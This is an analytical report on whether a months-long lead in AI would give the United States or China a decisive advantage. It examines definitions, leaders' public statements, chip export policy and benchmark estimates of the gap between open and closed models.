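# How Leaders Judge Whether a Lead in AI Will Be Decisive

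## What it takes for a lead to be decisive

Governments and companies are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most of the mental work people do. Among states, the contest between the United States and China gets the most attention. Whoever is ahead has to judge what a lead of some months will give them. A leader who expects a short lead to bring lasting dominance has reason to hurry, accept safety risks and refuse agreements that would slow everyone down. Most of those risks offer very little to a leader who expects the rival to have much the same technology a little later.

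### The basic terms

A capability lead is the distance between the leader's best AI systems and a rival's best, usually stated in months. A first-mover advantage is a gain that comes from being first, and it may or may not last. A company can be six months ahead technically and earn nothing from it, or it can win customers who stay long after the rival has caught up. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses "first-mover advantage" only for a time-limited lead, and "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

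Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, but definitions differ on how broad that range must be. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. The charter of the AI company OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Sytsma goes further and models AGI as a perfect substitute for human labour. Being first to AGI is therefore less conclusive than it sounds, because a country could be the first to meet the CNAS definition and still be years away from the economy that Sytsma describes.

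An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. It matters here because a lead in AI would then widen itself. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces it through the writer Vernor Vinge to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety who thought the process might take only days or hours, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

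Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the strongest term in the debate, "decisive strategic advantage". An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", in the wording used by Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis. The definition requires only the ability to dominate, which the actor might never use. A state that could win a war against its main rival, but only at great cost, would not qualify. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the actor must be able to hold its position indefinitely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the result as a move from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy, so at most one party can win a contest for this advantage.

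Commercial dominance is much weaker than military dominance. A company with most of a market's customers and profits still operates under laws that a state enforces, whereas a militarily dominant power can defeat or coerce armed opponents. In the discussion beneath Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought it much more likely that others would confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. Even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would give a team with a billion-dollar budget only a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano allowed an exception for a jump in capability so fast that it caught everyone else unprepared.

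### Five estimates in one

A leader who concludes that a lead will be decisive has made at least five estimates, often without separating them: how large the lead is, how long it will last, whether the side ahead can turn it into a decisive advantage in that time, how the rival will respond, and what losses using it will bring.

The size of a lead is hard to express as a number of months. Sytsma's model tracks three gaps between leader and follower: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. A country can have better AI than its rival but use it less widely. Rivals may also keep their best systems to themselves, which would make a comparison of released models a poor measure of the gap between their best ones.

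How long a lead lasts depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology to rivals and through an economy by imitation, theft, trade or adoption. The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* (2026), judges that China is behind the United States in AI, but not by years. If an American laboratory reached superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely. Wang therefore doubts that there will be a monopoly to exploit unless the advantage is decisive at once.

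Much depends on the words "at once", and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows why they are hard to apply. The paper models a pause in AI development. In one calibration, the leader waits the full 36 months while the follower keeps advancing and overtakes the frozen frontier. Yet after restarting, the leader still reaches a later, more advanced milestone first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from and must rely on its own research, which runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. The follower's temporary lead is decisive only if it is worth something before anyone reaches the milestone. The paper assumes that it is, but acknowledges that this assumption does not come from the physical side of the model.

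Conversion means turning a technical capability into usable military power, economic output or profit, and many analysts expect a short lead to run out during this process. CNAS argues that building AGI first "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because the AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks and do so cost-effectively compared with other options. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) argues that an American lead of three to seven months over openly released Chinese models is effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that the security leaders interviewed for it often named adoption as the decisive factor. One of them, the former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, compared the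 problem to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut.

This argument is good for anything that needs new equipment, training and doctrine, but weaker for cyberattacks, which a leader might carry out with the AI itself and hardly any new forces. A leader therefore has to specify how it would use the lead before it can judge whether a given number of months would be decisive.

A rival also has to decide how to respond to a lead. Mateusz fairly objects that the case for racing is straightforward only if the United States is alone in the world. Pruet and colleagues consider a simple scenario in which one nation is permanently behind and can either try to cripple the leader's AI programme or wait. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the follower loses by attacking and can tolerate the result of waiting. If they arrive abruptly and look decisive, waiting may risk more damage than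 a war would. Such a follower fears what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling", in which the leader uses its advantage to undermine the follower's survival. So the more decisive a lead appears, the stronger a rival's reasons to act against it early.

Such an attack would be preventive, meaning that the attacker strikes now because it expects to be weaker later. A preemptive attacker strikes because it believes the enemy is about to attack. Writers on AI often blur the two; Mateusz, for instance, uses "pre-emptive" for a Chinese strike meant to stop the United States from acquiring decisive AI. The distinction matters because a preventive attacker acts on a forecast of what a lead will be worth, and that forecast is made up of the same five estimates.

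The estimate people most often leave out is how much loss and moral harm using a lead would cause. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still, on Mateusz's reading, failed. (Iraq is a doubtful example, since the invasion did remove the government.) A more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have often driven outsiders away by force. A modern state could certainly destroy them, but no state has managed to impose its will on them without doing more moral harm than it would accept. Mateusz concedes, however, that outsiders have little to gain there.

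These cases show that whether a lead is decisive depends partly on who holds it. A lead that is enough for a government willing to accept mass killing may be far too small for one that is not. Even a ruthless government has to consider retaliation, above all when the rival has nuclear weapons.

### Why the estimates do not simply multiply

Suppose, for illustration, that all five estimates must turn out well and that each has a 70% chance of doing so. If they are independent, the chance that all five turn out well is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A leader who is fairly confident about each estimate should then expect the overall judgement to fail about five times in six. For even odds overall, each estimate would need about an 87% chance of turning out well.

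Multiplying the five estimates gives a useful warning, but it is a poor way to calculate the probability that a lead will be decisive. The result depends on how finely someone divides the problem, so ten steps at 70% each give less than 3% even though nothing about the world has changed. The bigger problem is that the five estimates depend on one another. A lead that widens itself would be larger, last longer and leave more time for conversion, which would improve several estimates together. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the first, AI research accelerates itself and each estimate has a 90% chance of turning out well. In the second, leads erode and each has a 50% chance. Each estimate still has a 70% chance overall, but the probability that all five turn out well is now about 31%, nearly double the 17% that multiplying gives, and almost all of it comes from the first world.

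Dependence between these probabilities can also hurt the leader, because a lead large enough to look decisive is the kind most likely to provoke sabotage or attack. Multiplying the probabilities is sound only when each one takes the earlier conditions as given. The probability of conversion, for example, must assume a lead of the stated size and duration. Few people who argue about the AI race state their estimates this way.

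### Will the lead erode or compound?

Sytsma describes two broad expectations. In the first, AGI transforms the economy but spreads like earlier technologies, as rivals invest, imitate and shift resources, and the only real uncertainty is how fast they catch up. The recent record of AI gives this view a good deal of support. The Modern War Institute at West Point estimates that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best systems by about three months, and that frontier capabilities reach consumer-grade hardware within twelve months. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside developers produced their own variants within weeks.

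On the second expectation, AI differs from earlier technologies because a lead in it can compound. Bostrom accepts that imitation works against a leader, and finds that gaps of a few months to a few years were typical of strategically important technology races in the twentieth century, but a gap of that size might be enough in AI. In his example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence at month twelve, while its follower doesn't reach the self-improvement point until month fifteen. A modest lead has become an enormous gap in capability, even though both projects were in the race at the same time. This result depends on how steeply capability rises in the last three months, which Bostrom supports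 with an argument but no measurement.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that the compounding view does not need so sudden a jump, and Sytsma cites the argument as a reason to take economic mechanisms seriously. Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, the sceptics' view that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo reasoned that a state 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. At the faster speed, the necessary lead would shrink to between three years and about four months. The leading project would not have to out-invent the rest of the world, because it could add its own secret discoveries to all the public ones and so always have more to work with than any competitor. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over, even if progress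 was gradual.

A few months later Kokotajlo found a serious mistake in the argument, which had treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay one year ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind represents public research. Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that a lead would probably last, but still held that short leads are common and could be enough in a fast-moving world.

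The correction is more useful than the original argument because it shows that the two camps should be arguing about how much of the leader's progress comes from work that nobody else can use. If that share is small, faster progress shrinks the lead. But the erosion view loses its main support if AI systems inside one laboratory come to do most of the important research and the laboratory can keep the results secret.

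A rival can also catch up in one respect without catching up in all. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match leading American systems at a fraction of the cost, and many people took this as proof that the gap was closing. A companion essay to Sytsma's report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, objects that equally capable models do not guarantee equal economies.

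### Three ways to be too sure

Since the estimates are so uncertain, a leader's confidence in them matters almost as much as their content. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) uses a ten-question quiz to distinguish three errors that are all called overconfidence. A student who thinks she got five answers right when she got three has overestimated herself. If she thinks her score was the best in the class when half the class did better, the error is overplacement. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. It shows up when researchers ask people a question, such as the length of the Nile, and have them give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer. Their ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

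All three errors can occur in an AI race. A government may overestimate how quickly its own armed forces will adopt AI, overplace itself against a rival whose laboratories it cannot see into, or announce that its lead is six months when the evidence supports anything from two to twelve. But a leader who makes one of these errors will not necessarily make the others. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate their own performance but wrongly believe that they did worse than others, while on easy tasks both errors reverse. They attribute this to people knowing little about their own results and even less about anyone else's. Converting an AI lead into power is surely hard, so leaders may not always rank themselves too high. Overprecision is the most persistent of the three errors.

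No single kind of evidence covers all five estimates. Leaders' statements and documents show what they believed, or wanted others to believe, but not whether they were right. Measurements of AI systems bear mainly on the size and duration of a lead. Economic and game-theory models and technical arguments about feasibility show what follows from assumptions that still need defending. The history and statistics of markets, weapons and wars record real outcomes, but for technologies that could not improve themselves. Experiments and simulation games can isolate errors of judgement, though usually in people who will not bear the consequences. None of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed expressed confidence that they could predict how AI will change international security.

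## What leaders have said and done about the lead

Officials rarely admit that kind of doubt in public. Their speeches, plans and decisions still give some idea of how much they expect a lead to matter, though they also make public statements to persuade an audience.

### From a sliding scale to the largest possible lead

The American position hardened shortly before ChatGPT appeared. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had long used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain key technologies. He said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, and called for "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He mentioned AI only as one of several computing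 technologies and did not mention AGI. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

A government might want the largest possible lead because it expects a large lead to be decisive, or because it expects any lead to shrink and wants a cushion. Sullivan seemed closer to the second view when he warned that nothing about American strength was inevitable and that the competitor would spend almost without limit to overtake it. But The Wire China lists an AGI lead over China among the reported motives for Biden's chip controls, so some officials may have had a decisive lead in mind.

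In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. The argument rests mostly on that comparison. The wartime project ended in a bomb that either worked or didn't, and no other country had one for four years. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) objects that AI is not a discrete project with a clear endpoint. A year after the recommendation, President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project, but to launch the Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to scientific research.

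The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The White House page for it, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race for "global dominance" in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and security benefits. Lawfare quotes the plan's comparison with the space race and replies that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", did give a criterion for winning. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* quotes him as saying that America wins if 80 percent of the world uses its technology stack, and loses if 80 percent uses China's. A country could meet this market-share target without AGI and without being able to coerce anybody, so "dominance" here means much less than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

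Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made the stronger claim. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further, saying that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won and that the American defence budget would not help (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*).

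Bessent was talking about a Chinese lead, but by the same reasoning Beijing would have to prevent an American one. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, said China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and would use its control of rare earths to prevent it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Gao does not speak for the government, but Bessent's argument leaves out this kind of response.

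### Kahl's dissent

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, rejects the idea of a single winner. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Kahl divides the race into separate contests over the most advanced models, computing power, the global spread of technologies and standards, and AI in physical systems such as robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, yet the two countries' best models already differ very little on everyday tasks such as summarising documents or writing routine code. Kahl therefore expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American firms ahead in advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper systems abroad and build AI into machines.

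The argument depends on those contests staying separate. They probably would if AI kept improving at a pace that factories and armies could follow. In an intelligence explosion, the side with the best models could use them to design better robots and chips, so a lead in one field might produce leads in the others. Kahl calls bipolarity the most plausible outcome but does not claim it is certain. In 2025, he and Jim Mitre had written only that the first-mover advantage "may not prove decisive" as frontier models become easier to obtain.

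### What the heads of AI companies want

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has set out a fuller argument than any official. In the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the same offer than fighting a stronger opponent.

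In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Amodei argued that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the best models for a while. That temporary lead might become a durable one because AI can help build better AI, though Amodei was not sure that it would. A year later, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Amodei expected AI to do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, after which progress could speed up further.

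This covers more of the five estimates than most statements do. It is weakest on the period before the coalition is clearly superior, because it depends on adversaries waiting for the offer instead of acting early.

Other company heads have been blunter, and have usually asked the government for something at the same time. Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the advertisement linked to a letter with a five-point plan for winning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written about AGI arriving within a few years and the danger to the United States if China gets there first. The Wire China notes that companies use the same framing to ask for energy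 infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data. OpenAI has said that without these, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI".

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes AI chips and wants to sell them in China, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, then softened the remark within hours.

### What Beijing is trying to do

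Analysts disagree about whether China is in the same race. CNAS considers four interpretations of Beijing's approach to AGI and concludes that the truth is probably a messy mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it does not guide AI development in China as it does in Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

Kyle Chan, a Brookings scholar, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, says they want to exploit AI as a general-purpose technology. This view treats AI much like electricity, and American Affairs considers it perhaps the most influential one in Chinese practice and policy. It fits well with the official targets in the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, under which the State Council wants more than 70 percent of the relevant users to have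 adopted AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes the opposite view, that wide use and frontier research support each other and that AGI is a state goal. Its evidence includes an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping urged the Politburo, in Jamestown's translation, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". "Decisive" is the translator's word. The Chinese phrase, 占领先机, means something closer to getting in early, so it is poor evidence that Xi expects a lead to be decisive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that China pursues adoption and AGI at the same time and backs several technical routes to AGI, including brain-inspired systems and AI that learns in robots. Some Chinese company heads talk much as their American counterparts do. Brookings'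 *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) names Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba as exceptions who speak of AGI.

Chinese scholars tend to treat the American lead as real but temporary. In June 2026, Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong and two co-authors compared the countries layer by layer. They found the United States far ahead in chips and infrastructure, China ahead in energy and applications, and the gap in models narrowing to "a manageable range". According to Chow (2026), they wrote that the American "moat" still deters and delays competitors, but that China could dismantle it within 10 to 20 years. Given that timetable, they seem to assume that AGI won't decide the contest within five years.

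Chinese readers also take American language seriously. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao complains that talk of winning now dominates policy discussion in Washington. The scholar Lu Chuanying, writing for China-US Focus, traces an American strategy of AGI leadership back through the first Trump administration, but the documents Lu names for those years have only "artificial intelligence" in their titles. If others in Beijing read these documents the same way, they may see a longer and more deliberate American race for AGI than there was.

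### Two surprises

DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026 gave American officials a reason to revise their estimates in public. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that in late 2022 some experts put the American lead at three years or more. By the time of R1, people were estimating it in months. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and ranked third on a test of tasks from 44 occupations, according to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026). After Moonshot and Alibaba released new models, the lead seemed for the first time to be only weeks. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow.

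Sacks argued for light regulation throughout, although his estimate of the lead changed each time. After R1, he wrote that the race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in early June 2026 Sacks, who had left the AI czar's job but still advised the president, put the lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it. When Kimi K3 came out, he blamed bans on data centres, state regulation and proposals for federal approval of new models. Without "permissionless innovation", he said, "we'll watch our lead evaporate" (Asianet Newsable, *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Light regulation may well be right whatever the size of the lead, but in that case the size of the lead is not a reason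 for it.

Other officials explained the surprise in a way consistent with American superiority. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had secretly trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model, a technique called distillation, and had obtained servers with restricted Nvidia chips. Bessent threatened sanctions. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, also reports that some industry experts doubted that Fable could be the main source because the two models launched so close together. The White House had also accused DeepSeek of distillation after the release of R1.

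If Kratsios's accusation of copying is correct, it supports the view that the United States is ahead, and a company that learns by copying the leader will find it hard to overtake. But a lead that a rival can erase by copying within weeks of a launch is unlikely to last long enough to be decisive.

Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, but Kimi K3 seems to have made less of an impression on him. About a month after its release, he said the United States was leading China "by a lot", according to IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). In September he put the lead at "at least a year", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In early October, Sullivan, by then teaching at Harvard, put it at "six months or so". Both men have had access to American intelligence, but their estimates, made within two weeks of each other,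 differed by a factor of two. Sullivan attributed the lead mainly to chips. He said in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) that China makes only about 4 percent as many as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent.

### The estimates nobody makes

| Statement | Estimates it addresses | Estimates it leaves out |
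|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, 2022 | Size (in chips); rival's effort to catch up | Duration, conversion, losses |
| Review Commission, 2024 | Conversion, by analogy | Size, duration, rival's response, losses |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Conversion, through standards | Duration, rival's response, losses |
| Sacks, 2025–26 | Size, duration; conversion as market share | Rival's response, losses |
| Bessent, 2026 | Conversion (of a Chinese lead); "China won't pause" | Size, duration, losses |
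| Trump, 2026 | Size | All the others |
| Sullivan, 2026 | Size; China's readiness for a deal | Duration, conversion, losses |
| Amodei, 2024–26 | Duration, conversion; rival's eventual surrender | Rival's early resistance, losses |
| Li Cheng, 2026 | Size, duration | Military conversion, rival's response, losses |
| Kahl, 2026 | Size, duration, conversion | Losses |

No row includes the losses that would come from using a lead. This omission is most understandable for Kahl, because the issue hardly arises in a world without a winner, but it is serious for anyone who expects victory. Sullivan did warn in 2026 of a "race to the bottom" on safety, but that is a harm of getting ahead, and using the lead afterwards would add to it.

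Leaders may have thought about losses without mentioning them in public. A treasury secretary is unlikely to discuss publicly the losses that coercing China would involve, and governments may have classified assessments that answer all five questions. Leaders also choose their public words for effect. The Straits Times reported that Bessent's September remarks appeared to be aimed at Americans who object to data centres in their neighbourhoods. Edelman, a guest on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), judged that the United States and China both use talk of a race for other ends, and that the Americans do so more.

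Companies have even more to gain from the belief that a lead will be decisive. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that its loudest believers are AI laboratories and their investors, who profit from light regulation and public money. Graylin himself spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American firms. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* cites a columnist who called China's progress a "gift" to American AI companies because it strengthens their case against regulation.

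Insiders sometimes accuse each other of arguing from self-interest. After the release of Kimi K3, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, suggested that the administration's best move was to create regulatory risk around Chinese open-weight models, though he later said this was a prediction, not a recommendation. Sacks called the idea "completely unacceptable" and accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Speakers may still be sincere, since people often believe what benefits them, but a speech is weak evidence of how a leader would act when acting requires a sacrifice.

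### What the chip sales suggest

A government that thought a lead of a few months would be decisive should be very reluctant to sell its rival good chips. American policy moved in that direction under Biden. In 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its 2022 export rules, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips that fell within the limits. In January 2025 it added a framework that capped exports to most of the world.

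Trump's record is less consistent. His administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025, dropped the wider framework in May and allowed H20 sales again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China would not get America's best chip, or its second or third best, but should get enough to keep its developers hooked on American technology. In December, Trump agreed to sell China the H200, which Kahl describes as Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* notes that the US government would take a 25 percent fee.

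Kahl thinks the H200 decision reflects a belief that selling "good enough" chips can earn money and entrench American standards without endangering the lead in innovation. That belief fits Sacks's 80 percent very well. It is hard to reconcile with Bessent's "no day after tomorrow", because someone who took that phrase literally would not sell a rival the means of catching up in exchange for a quarter of the sale price. But the sale does not prove that Trump considers the lead unimportant. He may think it is too large for the H200 to threaten, or he may have made a concession to help trade talks.

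According to Graylin, the Chinese government made its companies seek approval before buying H200s, and remarks by Lutnick in 2026 suggested that none had yet been sold. If Chinese leaders expected the next year or two to settle the contest, they would presumably have let companies buy every chip on offer. Restricting purchases slows Chinese laboratories now in return for a stronger domestic chip industry later, which makes sense in the 10-to-20-year contest that Li Cheng describes. The companies may be in more of a hurry than the government, if Kratsios and Sullivan are right about restricted servers and smuggling.

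The leaders' own meetings offer weak evidence for the same conclusion. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In Guldogan's *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi* (2026), Trump is reported as saying that Xi described the two countries as "fighting for it" and everyone else as far behind. *Trump-Xi Summit Focused On 'Strategic Stability' Despite Limited Major Breakthroughs* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that they announced nothing on advanced chips such as the H200. In September they agreed on a channel for AI incidents, with a dialogue to follow in November, while Trump ruled out slowing American development. Such a channel doesn't reduce either side's lead, so agreeing to it reveals little about what either man thinks the lead is worth. An agreement to slow down would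 reveal much more, but in October Sullivan did not think China was ready for one.

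## Measurements of how large the lead is and how fast it closes

Trump's "at least a year" and Sullivan's "six months or so" may conflict less than they seem to, because a gap in months depends heavily on how analysts measure it. They usually take the follower's best score on a test, find the date when the leader first reached that score, and count the time since.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. A look-back gap grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better, so people who measure on release days will report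 smaller gaps than people who measure on other days.

The method also covers only the past. Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 led all public models that day with 368, and the 93-day figure doesn't show how long Moonshot will need to reach that score.

### Why the number of months changes

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-2026, was about three to six months behind US models, depending on the test. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matched it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on another Artificial Analysis index, a gap of 3.4 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a gap of about six months. In cybersecurity, CAISI matched it with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which implies a gap of about four months.

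By CAISI's tests, then, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general. The research institute Epoch AI finds the opposite pattern for open-weight models as a group. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used its general index, while Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used its cybersecurity index in October. Britain's AI Security Institute got four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

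Private tests tend to show larger gaps than public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public ones. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. If so, private tests are the better guide to how a model will do on work it has never seen.

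Open-weight models are a convenient but imperfect stand-in for Chinese models, since some are American. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, about three months further back than Kimi. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 compares American and Chinese models directly, and put the gap at 2.7% in March, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). The figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464.

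The percentage means very little because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing which models beat which. The 39-point difference is more informative because, on the Elo scale also used in chess, it means that voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That margin is narrow, but voters' preferences are a poor test of whether a model can break into a network.

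A gap in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. It is roughly the gap in points divided by the leader's monthly progress. Edwards and Emberson's four months corresponded to 8 points on Epoch's index, so the leaders had been gaining about two points a month. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that closed models' advantage fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to 0.5 that August and almost nothing by February 2025, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Yet on yaroslavvb's chart, the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024. The two used different tests, but both can be right, because a follower can be almost as good as a slowly improving leader and still be many months behind.

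None of these estimates counts unreleased models, which could widen the gap or narrow it, since Chinese companies may have some too.

### One lead from beginning to end

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. It withheld the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own software first. The initial group included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. The hurry to patch only makes sense if the lead is temporary and others will get the same ability.

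AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The model completed an attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of them about writing exploits, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

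Although Anthropic was seven months ahead of trend, its lead over OpenAI was closer to four months, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month and was itself about three months ahead of trend. Some people thought there was no lead at all. In mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited outside tests suggesting that a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was just as good as Mythos. Epoch AI attributes similar claims about the ordinary GPT-5.5 to some testers having used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, and to both models scoring close to the maximum on several tests, which hid the difference between them.

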